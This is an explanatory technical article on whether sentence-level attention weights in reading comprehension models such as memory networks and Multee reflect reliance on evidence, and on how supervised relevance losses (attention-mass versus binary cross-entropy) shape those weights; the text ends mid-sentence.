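# Attention weights as evidence of which sentences a reading-comprehension model uses, and the effect of supervised relevance losses

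## What does an attention weight on a sentence measure, and what is reliance?

Reading-comprehension models, now almost always neural networks, answer questions about a passage of text. Many of them use attention, a calculation that gives each part of the passage a weight between 0 and 1 and mixes the parts in those proportions on the way to an answer. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether weights on sentences explain the answer, for example whether a weight of 0.60 on one sentence and 0.01 on another shows that the model used the first and ignored the second. Some have also tried to make this inference more reliable through training, for instance with a relevance loss, an extra penalty for weights that don't match the sentences people marked as evidence.

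Take this invented passage:

1. Ruth Amsel mends clocks at the Fenner workshop.
2. Her brother keeps bees.
3. The Fenner workshop stands in Kelsby.
4. The workshop opens at nine on weekdays.
5. Clocks with wooden cases take the longest to mend.

The question is "In which town does Ruth Amsel work?" The answer, Kelsby, requires two sentences. Sentence 1 links Amsel to the workshop, and sentence 3 links the workshop to the town. The other three sentences are distractors. Researchers call such questions multi-sentence or multi-hop, where a hop is one step from a fact to the next.

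### From scores to weights

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) introduced a memory network in which the attention calculation is very simple. The network turns the question into a vector (a list of numbers), *u*, and each sentence *i* into a vector *mᵢ*. The score of a sentence is the inner product of the two vectors, which is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score means that the sentence vector matches the question vector, in whatever sense of "match" the network learned in training.

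A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The result *pᵢ* is the sentence weight. Suppose the five sentences about Ruth Amsel score 3, 0, 3, 1 and 0.

| Sentence | Score | exp(score) | Sentence weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Amsel, workshop) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.45 |
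| 2 (bees) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 3 (workshop, Kelsby) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.45 |
| 4 (opening hours) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.06 |
| 5 (wooden cases) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The exponentials add up to about 44.9, and 20.09 divided by 44.9 is 0.45. The weights always add up to 1, so each one depends on the other sentences, and deleting a sentence raises the weights of all the rest. Softmax also magnifies differences between scores. Sentence 3 scores two points higher than sentence 4 and gets more than seven times its weight.

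In the last step, the network combines the sentences in a weighted sum. Each sentence has a second vector, *cᵢ*, which represents its content, and the network computes *o* = Σ pᵢcᵢ. It adds *o* to the question vector and converts the result into a probability for every possible answer. In a simple example, the content vectors have two entries, the first for "Amsel works at the workshop" and the second for "the workshop is in Kelsby". Sentence 1 has the content vector (1, 0), sentence 3 has (0, 1), and the distractors have (0, 0). The weighted sum is (0.45, 0.45).

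A sentence's attention weight is the factor by which the network multiplies that sentence's content vector before adding it to the others. The weight does not measure what the vector contains or what the network does with the sum.

### Datasets that mark the evidence

To judge whether attention weights fall on the right sentences, researchers need passages where someone has labeled those sentences. A sentence with this label is called a marked sentence. Much of the research uses labels from three collections.

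*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) released the bAbI tasks, 20 sets of synthetic stories with 1,000 training and 1,000 test questions each. A simulator moves characters and objects around a small world, writes the story, and supplies the answer and the relevant statements without human annotators. Most of the sentences in a story can be distractors. *What's my model inside of?* (2024) reports an average of 15.5 sentences per story in the task that requires two supporting facts and nearly 52 in the task that requires three.

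MultiRC, the dataset from *Looking Beyond the Surface* (Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2018), has 5,825 multi-sentence questions on 871 paragraphs of real prose from news, fiction, school textbooks and other sources. The question writers also marked the sentences needed to answer each question, on average 2.37 of the roughly 14 in a paragraph. Other workers then saw each question with one of its marked sentences at a time, and the researchers dropped the question if a majority thought any single sentence was enough. About 3,700 questions failed that check, although the instructions had asked for only multi-sentence questions. The question about Ruth Amsel might have failed too, since someone who saw only sentence 3 could easily guess Kelsby.

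HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is much larger. Crowd workers wrote its 112,779 questions, most of them about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, and marked the sentences that determine each answer, called supporting facts. In the version most relevant to attention, a model receives the two source paragraphs mixed with eight distractor paragraphs.

These marks are good, but annotators don't always agree on them. Yang and colleagues noticed that workers agreed less on the supporting facts than on the answers, and suggested that picking out evidence is more subjective. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built *ERASER*, a benchmark that combines seven datasets with human-marked evidence. For MultiRC, one of the seven, they compared new annotations with the existing ones on 99 documents and found agreement of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A mark records which sentences a person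 needs to justify the answer, so it depends on the question and the passage, not on any model.

### Reliance, and two ways for an explanation to be good

A model's reliance on a sentence is the degree to which its answer would change if that sentence were removed. A removal test measures this directly. The experimenter deletes or masks the sentence, runs the model again, and records how far the probability of the original answer falls.

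*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis (Sun, 2026), lists several problems with defining reliance this way. The shortened text may be unlike anything in the training data, the deletion may remove useful context along with the sentence, and the test may capture only one kind of dependence. Redundancy is another problem. If the passage had said twice that the workshop stands in Kelsby, deleting only one of the statements would change nothing, even if the model used both fully. Still, an experiment can check whether a model "used" a sentence in this sense, and Sun describes tests of this kind as the common way to assess highlighted text.

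Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Sentence weights are faithful if they are high where reliance is high and low where reliance is low. They are plausible if they look right to a reader, and the usual proxy for this is agreement with the marked sentences.

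An explanation can be persuasive without being faithful, or the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so a counterexample can always be found, and it is more practical to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

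### The right weights and the wrong route

Only one sentence in the Kelsby passage names a town. A model could therefore answer "in which town" questions correctly here by the crude rule of giving whatever town the passage mentions, without connecting Ruth Amsel to anything. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut.

Two hypothetical models both produce the weights in the table, 0.45 on sentence 1 and 0.45 on sentence 3, and hence the same weighted sum, (0.45, 0.45). In the first model, the later layers set the support for "Kelsby" to the smaller of the two entries, so both facts must be present. In the second, they use only the second entry. Both models answer "Kelsby" with support of 0.45. If sentence 1 is deleted, softmax redistributes the weight among the remaining four sentences, which raises the weight on sentence 3 to 0.81 and changes the sum to (0, 0.81). Support for "Kelsby" then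 drops to 0 in the first model and rises to 0.81 in the second.

The second model's attention weights match the human marks perfectly, but they are badly wrong about how much the model relied on sentence 1. The two models have identical attention weights, so this error could not be found from the weights and showed up only when a sentence was deleted.

Shortcuts of this sort are common in the datasets. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a single-hop model for HotpotQA. It reached an F1 of 67 (a score out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answer), about as good as the best multi-hop models of the time. People who did not see all the necessary paragraphs still answered over 80% of the questions. One cause Min and colleagues identify, also present in the Kelsby example, is that a question asking for a specific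 type of entity gives much of the answer away.

These figures seem inconsistent with Yang and colleagues' own estimate that only about 6% of a sample of HotpotQA's development and test questions could be answered from one paragraph. Part of the gap may come from the groups asking different things. A reader may need two paragraphs to be sure of an answer but only one to make a good guess, and training rewards a correct guess as much as an answer supported by proof.

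Larger models still have this problem. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in large language models, concludes that they frequently bypass the intermediate steps by using statistical associations. Newer evaluations therefore check more than the final answer. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) has a separate category for correct answers that use only some of the required hops, and *Omanic* (2026) supplies intermediate answers for 967 four-hop questions because high final accuracy can hide failures in the intermediate steps.

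DeYoung and colleagues measured the plausibility and faithfulness of attention weights for one model on MultiRC. To test plausibility, they ranked the words of each passage by attention and scored the ranking against the human marks. Attention scored 0.244, and a random ranking scored 0.186. To test faithfulness, they deleted the top-ranked words, in steps from 1% to 50% of the text, and recorded the average fall in the model's confidence. The fall was 0.036 for attention and 0.029 for random words, so attention was clearly more plausible than a random ranking but barely more faithful. LIME, which estimates importance by altering the input many times and fitting a simple model to the results, matched the marks less well than attention, at 0.208, but deleting its top words cut confidence by 0.213. A deletion test somewhat favors LIME because LIME also works by altering the input. These results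 also come from word weights in one network, so they do not establish how faithful sentence weights are in general. They are still evidence against using agreement with the marks as a substitute for a removal test.

### How researchers have read the weights

Researchers have long treated a match between attention weights and relevant sentences as evidence of reliance. Sukhbaatar and colleagues printed their network's weights for several bAbI stories beside the relevant statements. For the question "Where is John?", the statement that John travelled to the bathroom receives 0.60 in the first round of attention and 0.98 in the second, while an earlier statement that John went to the bedroom falls from 0.37 to 0.02. They write in the caption that the network successfully learns to focus on the correct sentences. The network was not trained on labels marking the relevant statements, which makes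 the match more impressive than it would be in a model trained to produce it. But they did not delete statements to see whether the answer changed, so these examples show only that the weights match the labels.

Li, Ren and colleagues (2022) drew a stronger conclusion in *Ask to Understand*. They started from an existing HotpotQA model that links the entities in a passage into a graph. They added a module that generates the simpler sub-questions behind each question, and trained the two together on a shared encoder, the part of the network that turns text into vectors. Answer F1 rose from 69.34 to 71.36. To test whether the model now understood the text more deeply, they compared its sentence-level attention with and without the new module. Attention increased on 79.51% of the supporting facts and decreased on the rest. They reasoned that more important sentences should get more attention,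 and took this as proof that the model had become more inclined to focus on meaningful information.

Their comparison can test plausibility, because it shows that for most marked sentences the weights moved towards what human annotators chose. It counts only the direction of each change, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.03 counts as much as one from 0.2 to 0.6. It cannot test faithfulness, because it does not measure what the answer would have been without a given sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines exclude this kind of evidence for faithfulness because human labels reflect a view of what the model should have done, whereas a faithful explanation has to describe what it did, including when it went wrong.

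Attention on the marked sentences may instead have risen because it helps with tasks other than answering, and the extra attention may contribute little to the answer. The answering module also predicts which sentences are supporting facts, and its F1 on that task rose from 82.24 to 83.33. The shared encoder must support writing sub-questions too.

Li and colleagues ran one experiment that changes the text. They used a version of HotpotQA with added decoy sentences, which copy the structure of a supporting fact but swap in other names. In the Kelsby passage, for example, a decoy might say that the Orrin workshop stands in Velby. The original model's F1 fell by 8.1 points and the new model's by 6.2. This is better evidence than the attention comparison that the new model depends less on shortcuts. However, the experiment measures only answers and does not link the smaller drop to the sentences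 that gained attention. Testing that link would require deleting the supporting facts one at a time for both models and checking whether the answers suffer most when the deleted sentence had the highest weight.

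## How do sentence weights enter the answer in a model built around them?

The memory network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues turns each sentence into vectors separately, so a sentence can affect the answer only through the attention calculation. Most later models mix information from different sentences much earlier. Multee, a question-answering network, is useful to examine because Trivedi, Kwon and colleagues built it around sentence weights and also published results for a version without them. They introduced it in *Repurposing Entailment for Multi-Hop Question Answering Tasks* (2019) and suggested that the component that computes the weights could help researchers understand the whole model's behavior.

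Multee roughly matched the best transformer models of its time on two datasets, but transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, have since replaced designs like it. Multee has a single weight per sentence and applies the weights at only two points, so a reader can follow them all the way to the answer, which is much harder to do in a transformer.

### Answering a question by entailment

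A premise entails a hypothesis if a reader can infer the hypothesis from it. *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a premise that costs grew more than expected at several airlines in a poll, which entails that some companies in the poll reported cost increases. The paper's network, ESIM, predicts whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy was 88.0% on a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs that people had written and labeled.

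To reuse a network with this training for questions about longer texts, Trivedi and colleagues convert the question and a candidate answer into one statement, the answer hypothesis. For example, "In which town does Ruth Amsel work?" and "Kelsby" become "Ruth Amsel works in Kelsby". Multee then estimates the probability that the passage entails this statement. A MultiRC question can have several correct answers, so the network evaluates each answer choice separately. Each answer choice therefore has its own sentence weights, and "Ruth Amsel works in Kelsby" and "Ruth Amsel works in Velby" can have quite different weights on the same five sentences.

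ESIM learned from one-sentence premises, which makes it difficult to apply to a whole passage. A simple workaround is to score each sentence separately and keep the highest score, but no single sentence in the Kelsby passage entails the hypothesis. Another is to join all the sentences into one long premise, but then the distractors can interfere. Trivedi and colleagues tried both on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The questions come without a passage, so the researchers retrieved sentences from a collection of science facts and from the lexical database WordNet. Keeping the highest score gave 47.6% accuracy, and joining the sentences gave 42.6%. Multee, which weighs the sentences before combining them, reached 55.8%.

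### How Multee computes the weights

A component called the relevance module produces the weights in three steps. It first passes each sentence, paired with the answer hypothesis, through ESIM, stopping just before the final classification. The result is a vector *xᵢ* for each sentence that represents how the sentence bears on the hypothesis.

The vectors then go through a BiLSTM, a network that processes a sequence in both directions and gives each item a new vector that also reflects the items around it. The new vector for sentence *i* is *cᵢ*. Finally, the module converts *cᵢ* into a score and applies softmax across the passage:

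αᵢ = softmax(Wᵀcᵢ + b)

Here αᵢ is the sentence weight, and *W* and *b* are learned during training. The model uses a BiLSTM because a sentence may matter only in combination with another. "Ruth Amsel mends clocks at the Fenner workshop" mentions no town, so its relevance to the hypothesis depends on the later sentence about where the workshop stands. Trivedi and colleagues use the BiLSTM only for continuous text, so they omit it for OpenBookQA. For MultiRC, they also add a binary cross-entropy relevance loss that compares the weights with the marked sentences.

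### Two joins

ESIM processes a premise and a hypothesis in stages. It assigns vectors to the words, runs a BiLSTM over them, matches the words of the hypothesis with those of the premise (cross-attention), runs another BiLSTM over the results and condenses everything into one vector. Multee runs two versions of this sequence, each of which processes the sentences one at a time up to some stage and then combines them into a passage. Trivedi and colleagues call this step a join.

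One version joins the sentences at the very end. ESIM has by then reduced each sentence to a single vector *hᵢ*, and the join is a weighted sum:

y = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

This is the same calculation as in the memory network.

The other version joins the sentences earlier, at cross-attention. For each sentence, cross-attention produces a table with one row per hypothesis word and one column per word of the sentence. The entry *M(j, k)* is the attention that hypothesis word *j* gives to sentence word *k*. The join multiplies every entry by the weight of the sentence it comes from, places the tables side by side, and divides each row by its total:

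M′(j, k) = α(k) · M(j, k) / Σₗ α(l) · M(j, l)

In this formula, α(k) is the weight of the sentence containing word *k*, and the sum runs over all words in the passage.

Suppose the hypothesis word "Kelsby" has an attention of 0.90 on the word "Kelsby" within sentence 3 and 0.50 on "workshop" within sentence 4. Multiplying by the weights from the earlier example, 0.45 for sentence 3 and 0.06 for sentence 4, gives entries of 0.405 and 0.03. If the attention within every sentence adds up to 1, so does the whole row, and the division changes nothing. Each sentence's share of the row then equals its weight. If all five weights were 1 instead, the row would add up to 5, the two entries would be 0.18 and 0.10 after the division, and every sentence would have an equal share of 0.2.

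The later stages turn the joined tables into a second vector for the passage. Multee concatenates this vector with the one from the weighted sum, and a small network uses the result to compute the probability that the passage entails the hypothesis.

### How a sentence with a low weight can still reach the answer

The cross-attention join scales only the attention table. It leaves the passage's word vectors unchanged, and ESIM then uses them directly. According to the equations of Chen and colleagues, the next stage combines each premise word's own vector with a blend of the hypothesis words that match it. A BiLSTM runs over the results for the whole premise, and the network summarizes its output by taking the average over all words and the largest value in each vector position. It does the same for the hypothesis and combines the four summaries.

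The sentence weights act on the hypothesis side, where they determine which passage words the network blends into each hypothesis word. They don't control the two summaries of the passage side. The average counts every word equally, whatever the weight of its sentence. Sentence 5 of the Kelsby passage, about wooden cases, has a weight of 0.02 but contains 9 of the passage's 34 words, so it supplies about 26% of the average. The other summary takes the largest value in each position, and a single word in a distractor can set any of those values.

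This reading combines the two papers' equations, and there is good reason to think it reflects the design and not a slip of notation. Trivedi and colleagues also define a join of word vectors that does multiply each vector by its sentence's weight, but Multee doesn't use it. AllenNLP, the software library they used to build the network, also documents an ESIM that encodes the premise and hypothesis again after matching them.

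Information can also cross between sentences before either join. In Multee, the word vectors and the first BiLSTM cover the whole paragraph, and only the later stages handle sentences separately. When those stages process sentence 3, "The Fenner workshop stands in Kelsby", the vector for "workshop" may already carry information about Ruth Amsel from sentence 1. The network could then put nearly all its weight on sentence 3 and still rely on sentence 1. This affects the weighted sum as much as the cross-attention join, because *hᵢ* no longer summarizes sentence *i* alone.

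Some of the mixing happens in the text itself. For MultiRC, Trivedi and colleagues ran software that finds pronouns referring to something in another sentence and replaces them with the words they stand for. "Her brother keeps bees" might become "Ruth Amsel's brother keeps bees". In one passage they print, the phrase "a picture of a tree for her teacher" appears in three sentences in a row, apparently because the software copied it from the first into the other two. Deleting the first sentence after this step would leave the phrase in the other two, whereas deleting it beforehand might remove the phrase from the passage. A removal test on Multee could therefore give different values for the model's reliance on the same sentence, depending on when the sentence is deleted.

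A sentence can also influence the weights of other sentences. The BiLSTM in the relevance module lets sentence 2 affect the score of sentence 3, and softmax makes every weight depend on all the scores. So a sentence with a low weight could still affect which sentence gets a high one.

The architecture permits all of this, but the equations can't show how much a trained Multee uses any of these routes. The only evidence in the paper is indirect. Trivedi and colleagues trained versions with just one of the joins:

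| Join | OpenBookQA accuracy | MultiRC F1a | MultiRC F1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention only | 45.8 | 67.2 | 71.1 |
| Final layer only | 51.0 | 68.3 | 71.5 |
| Both | 55.8 | 68.3 | 71.7 |

F1a pools all the answer choices in the dataset, and F1m averages over questions. On MultiRC, the version with only the weighted sum matches the full model on F1a and scores 0.2 points lower on F1m. Someone who wanted readable weights could therefore remove the cross-attention join there, along with the unscaled word vectors, with almost no drop in score. The mixing in the lower layers would remain. On OpenBookQA, the same change would lower the score by 4.8 points.

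### Results without the weights

To test whether the weights help, Trivedi and colleagues ran an ablation, comparing the full network with a version that sets every sentence weight to 1. For MultiRC, they also compared weights learned only from the correct answers with weights learned from both the correct answers and the relevance loss.

| Sentence weights | OpenBookQA accuracy | MultiRC F1a | MultiRC F1m |
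|---|---|---|---|
| All set to 1 | 50.6 | 67.3 | 70.3 |
| Learned | 55.8 | 67.4 | 71.0 |
| Learned, with relevance loss | – | 68.3 | 71.7 |

OpenBookQA has no marked sentences for its questions, so the last version exists only for MultiRC.

Learned weights raised accuracy on OpenBookQA by 5.2 points. On MultiRC they raised F1a by 0.1, and the relevance loss added another 0.9. The paper gives 95% confidence intervals of 4.3 points for baseline accuracy on OpenBookQA and 1.3 points on MultiRC. Accuracy intervals are only a rough guide to F1a, but the combined F1a gain of 1.0 is smaller than the MultiRC interval and could be noise. The total F1m gain of 1.4 points is about the size of that interval.

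The OpenBookQA result is more convincing, though not overwhelming. The test set has 500 questions, so 5.2 points is 26 questions. Both versions answered the same questions, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many questions only one version got right. By the usual test for paired results, a net gain of 26 is significant at the 5% level if there were fewer than about 175 such questions, which is plausible for two networks this similar. However, the table has only one score per version, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

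The version without weights may also have a small disadvantage unrelated to choosing sentences. With every weight at 1, the final-layer join becomes a plain sum, which tends to grow with the number of sentences. Chen and colleagues avoided sums inside ESIM because sums can be sensitive to length, and they got significantly better results with averages and maximums. A fairer comparison would give each of *n* sentences a weight of 1/*n*.

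Trivedi and colleagues suggest that Multee as a whole gained more on OpenBookQA than on MultiRC because of the distractor sentences. The same explanation fits the ablation, where the weights mattered much more on OpenBookQA. In MultiRC, the distractors come from the same paragraph and are often irrelevant, so they rarely suggest a wrong answer. For OpenBookQA, the researchers retrieved as many sentences for each wrong answer as for the right one, so a model that treats them all alike has plenty of support for the wrong answers.

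This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they didn't test it, for example by adding misleading sentences to MultiRC passages. The relevance module also differs between the datasets. On MultiRC it includes a BiLSTM that has to learn from the question-answering data alone, whereas the ESIM part is already trained on entailment. Perhaps the module had too little data to learn good weights for MultiRC without the marked sentences. The improvement with the relevance loss, if real, would fit that explanation.

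### Useful weights and faithful weights

The ablation tests whether sentence weights help the model answer questions. On OpenBookQA, a network with sentence weights probably answers more questions correctly than one without them. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, ran a similar comparison on text classification, with attention frozen at equal weights, and treated it as a preliminary check. If a model does just as well without learned attention, they argue, there is no point in using the attention as an explanation. The sentence weights pass this check on OpenBookQA but do not clearly pass it on MultiRC, least of all when they are learned without the relevance loss.

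A model that passes the check may still have weights that are unfaithful for a given answer. The ablation changes all the weights together and deletes no text, so it can't show how removing one sentence would affect one answer. It also compares different networks. Trivedi and colleagues must have trained the version with the relevance loss separately, and probably did the same for the version with all weights at 1. A network that never had useful sentence weights can learn to compensate in its other layers. Its score then shows how well a network can do without the weights, not how the original network used them.

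Weights can raise a network's score even when the network ignores a sentence with a high weight. Suppose sentence 2 of the Kelsby passage read "Her brother keeps bees in Velby", and the network used the shortcut of choosing the town with the most weighted support. With equal weights, Kelsby and Velby tie, and the network has to guess. With a weight of 0.45 on sentences 1 and 3 and 0.02 on sentence 2, it correctly chooses Kelsby. An ablation over many such questions would show that the weights help a great deal. But the network does not use the content of sentence 1, despite its weight of 0.45, because that sentence contains no town.

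In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020), Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, including four of Multee's five designers, measured how far good scores depend on connecting the evidence. They tested XLNet, a large transformer of the time, on HotpotQA. For a question with two supporting facts, they ran the model twice, leaving out a different fact each time, and kept the more confident answer. A model that answers correctly this way has not connected the facts, since it never had both at once. XLNet's answer F1 on the full passages was 71.9, but only 17.5 of those points came from answers, or parts of answers, that it could not also get under this restriction. A much simpler network gained about as many points from such answers. XLNet therefore often had no need to connect the facts, though it may still have used both when both were present.

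## Why does one relevance loss concentrate attention and another spread it?

For MultiRC, Multee learned its sentence weights partly from a relevance loss, which training adds to the usual penalty for wrong answers:

total loss = answer loss + λ × relevance loss

The constant λ controls how much the marks count. Trivedi and colleagues tried two relevance losses on the same network. One put nearly all the attention weight on one or two sentences, and the other spread it over several. The two versions also differed greatly in how many correct answers they found. The formulas explain most of the difference in the weights, but the difference in the answers is harder to explain.

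### Two penalties for the same marks

Let αᵢ be the weight of sentence *i*, and let yᵢ be 1 if annotators marked the sentence and 0 if they didn't. The attention-mass loss, which Trivedi and colleagues call IR Sum, is the total weight on unmarked sentences:

L_mass = Σᵢ αᵢ(1 − yᵢ) = 1 − M

Here *M* is the total weight on marked sentences, and the loss depends only on *M*. If sentences 1 and 3 of the Kelsby passage have a combined weight of 0.90, the loss is 0.10, whether each has 0.45 or one has all 0.90.

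Binary cross-entropy (BCE) treats every sentence as a separate yes-or-no prediction:

L_BCE = −Σᵢ [yᵢ ln αᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − αᵢ)]

A marked sentence adds −ln αᵢ to the loss, which is 0 when the weight αᵢ is 1 and grows without limit as αᵢ approaches 0. An unmarked sentence adds −ln(1 − αᵢ), which is close to αᵢ when αᵢ is small. Software often averages these terms instead of summing them, but this changes only the scale of the loss.

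Suppose a passage has five sentences and the first two are marked.

| Sentence weights | Attention-mass loss | BCE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.04 | 2.96 |
| 0.46, 0.46, 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.63 |

The mass loss is lower for the peaked weights, and BCE is lower for the spread weights. Nearly all of the peaked weights' BCE of 2.96 comes from sentence 2, since −ln 0.06 is 2.81.

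However, the peaked weights have the lower mass loss only because they put 0.96 on the marked sentences instead of 0.92. Weights of 0.48, 0.48, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 would also have a mass loss of 0.04. The loss is at its minimum whenever *M* is 1, no matter how the weight is split between the marked sentences. So the minimum doesn't explain why attention becomes peaked, and the explanation has to come from how training approaches it.

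### How the mass loss widens a lead

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Each training step computes how fast the loss changes as each adjustable number rises, which is called the gradient, and then moves the number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For sentence weights, the relevant numbers are the scores *sₖ* that go into the softmax.

If the score of sentence *k* rises slightly, its own weight grows at the rate αₖ(1 − αₖ), and the weight of every other sentence *i* shrinks at the rate αᵢαₖ. Adding up these changes over the marked sentences gives the rate of change of *M*, which is αₖ(yₖ − M). Since the mass loss is 1 − M, its gradient is the negative of this:

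∂L_mass / ∂sₖ = −αₖ(yₖ − M)

Gradient descent therefore raises the score of a marked sentence in proportion to αₖ(1 − M) and lowers the score of an unmarked one in proportion to αₖM. The factor 1 − M is the same for all marked sentences, so the score of the one with the most weight rises fastest, and its lead over the others grows with each step.

Suppose the two marked sentences start with weights of 0.30 and 0.20, and three unmarked sentences share the remaining 0.50 equally. At first, the score of sentence 1 rises at a rate of 0.15 and the score of sentence 2 at 0.10. If training adjusts the scores directly in very small steps, the weights are about 0.83 and 0.13 by the time *M* reaches 0.96. The weight of sentence 1 has gone from 1.5 times that of sentence 2 to more than six times.

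Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, proved that a closely related loss has this effect in the extreme. They studied classifiers that need to produce only one of several acceptable labels for an input. A common loss for this task is −ln M, where *M* is the total probability of the acceptable labels. For a simple one-layer classifier trained on a single example, they showed that all the probability ends up on the acceptable label that started with the highest probability. If several acceptable labels tie for highest, they share the probability equally.

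The gradient of −ln *M* is the gradient of the mass loss divided by *M*. The two gradients point in the same direction, so with small steps both losses lead to the same weights, though at different speeds. In a real network, changing one parameter affects the scores of many sentences, and the answer loss also changes the weights, so the proof is only a guide to what happens in Multee. Zombori and colleagues also note that their results are only approximate in networks with hidden layers, although in one of their tests a network with ten hidden layers converged to a single label.

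The extreme case can also take a long time to reach. In a test with three labels, two of them acceptable, their one-layer classifier needed about 8,400 to 9,900 steps. As *M* approaches 1, the gradient of the mass loss shrinks towards 0, and the answer loss has more influence on how the weight is divided among the marked sentences.

They propose another loss that doesn't favor the leader. In terms of sentences, with *R* marked sentences in the passage, it is

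ln(1 − M) − (1/R) Σ ln αᵢ

where the sum runs over the marked sentences. Its gradient is the same for every marked sentence, −1/R, so their scores rise together and the ratios between their weights stay fixed. Training Multee with this loss would be a way to test how much of the peaked attention comes from early leads.

### How BCE evens out the weights

The BCE formula is easier to understand after comparing it with a loss that has an explicit target. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a model to judge how one person or thing in a sentence regards another. They used words that annotators had marked as cues, and defined a target in which the marked words have equal weights and all others have 0. Their relevance loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from this target, a measure of how far one set of shares is from another.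 For *R* marked sentences instead of words, it is

KL = −ln R − (1/R) Σ ln αᵢ

with the sum again over the marked sentences. It is 0 when each of them has a weight of exactly 1/R and positive otherwise. For the five-sentence passage, it is 0.77 with the peaked weights and 0.08 with the spread ones.

Applied to softmax weights, BCE contains the same sum of logarithms, so it can be rewritten as

L_BCE = R ln R + R × KL − Σ ln(1 − αᵢ)

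where the sum now runs over the unmarked sentences. With the minus sign in front, that last part is never negative, and neither is the KL divergence. Both are 0 only when the marked sentences share all the weight equally. The lowest possible BCE is therefore *R* ln *R*, which is 0 for one marked sentence, 1.39 for two and 3.30 for three. Part of the loss always remains when there are two or more marked sentences, because their weights cannot all be 1 if the total is 1. A passage with three marked sentences can have a higher BCE than one with two even if its weights fit the marks better.

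If only one sentence is marked, both losses are lowest when that sentence has all the weight. They conflict only when several sentences are marked, and the average MultiRC question has more than two.

Gradient descent on BCE also evens out the weights of the marked sentences. When the unmarked sentences have little weight, it changes the score of marked sentence k at a rate of about 1 − Rαₖ, so the score rises if the sentence has less than an equal share of the attention (1/R) and falls if it has more. The table shows the exact rates for the two marked sentences in the earlier examples.

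| Weights of sentences 1 and 2 | Mass loss, change in scores | BCE, change in scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.20 | +0.15 and +0.10 | +0.58 and +0.72 |
| 0.90 and 0.06 | +0.036 and +0.002 | −0.76 and +0.88 |

When sentences 1 and 2 have weights of 0.90 and 0.06, the mass loss hardly changes their scores, and the small change still widens the gap. BCE lowers the score of sentence 1 and strongly raises that of sentence 2.

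Before Multee, Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016) compared losses of these kinds in *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention*. They trained a translation model's attention on word alignments from a program that links each translated word to the source words it corresponds to. When a translated word had several links, they divided the target weight evenly among those source words. On Chinese-to-English development data, cross-entropy with this target, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, reached 40.0 BLEU (a score out of 100 for overlap with reference translations). A loss based on the logarithm of the total weight on aligned words, similar to −ln M, reached 39.6, and squared error reached 39.4.

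*On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries* (2020) repeated the comparison for a model that turns questions into database queries. Squared error did best, 0.6 points above cross-entropy and 1.5 points above the logarithm of the total, −ln M. Cross-entropy beat −ln M in both comparisons, but the margins were small and the best loss differed. Alignments may be a weak test of the difference between cross-entropy and −ln M, because a word often aligns with just one other word, and the two formulas are then the same.

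### When the marks are hard to predict

The mass loss also produces peaked attention because a trained model has to predict the marks for new passages, not just fit known marks in a single passage.

Suppose that in many similar passages, annotators always mark sentence 1. They also mark either sentence 2 or sentence 3, equally often, and nothing in the text indicates which. The average mass loss is lowest, at 0, when sentence 1 has all the weight, because any weight on sentence 2 or 3 falls on an unmarked sentence half the time. More generally, if qᵢ is the probability that sentence *i* is marked and αᵢ is its attention weight, the average mass loss is 1 − Σ qᵢαᵢ. Putting all the weight on the sentence most likely to be marked minimizes this loss, even if another sentence is almost as likely.

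BCE heavily penalizes a weight close to 0 on a marked sentence. The average BCE in this example is lowest at weights of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so the model does better by giving some weight to both candidates, even though it is certain to be wrong about one of them.

The mass loss therefore treats any one of the marked sentences as sufficient. That suits the classifiers of Zombori and colleagues, which need only one acceptable label. In one case they study, two examples share an input, where one allows labels A or B and the other allows A or C. The right solution is to put all the probability on A. But the answer to a multi-sentence question may depend on sentence 1 together with sentence 2 or 3, and a model that concentrates its weight on sentence 1 would have little attention left for the others.

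Their experiments also show how much the starting point can matter. When they deliberately started with B and C ahead of A, training with −ln M failed to reach A in 20% of 30 runs with ten possible labels and in all 10 runs with a hundred.

If a model trained with the mass loss gives two marked sentences weights of 0.90 and 0.06, the gap may exist because one sentence received more weight early in training or because its mark was easier to predict. Equal weights in a model trained with BCE may simply reflect the even split that minimizes the loss. In both cases, the ratio of the weights does not measure how much the answer depends on each sentence.

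### Softmax weights or separate probabilities

BCE is more common with a sigmoid, a function that turns each score into its own probability:

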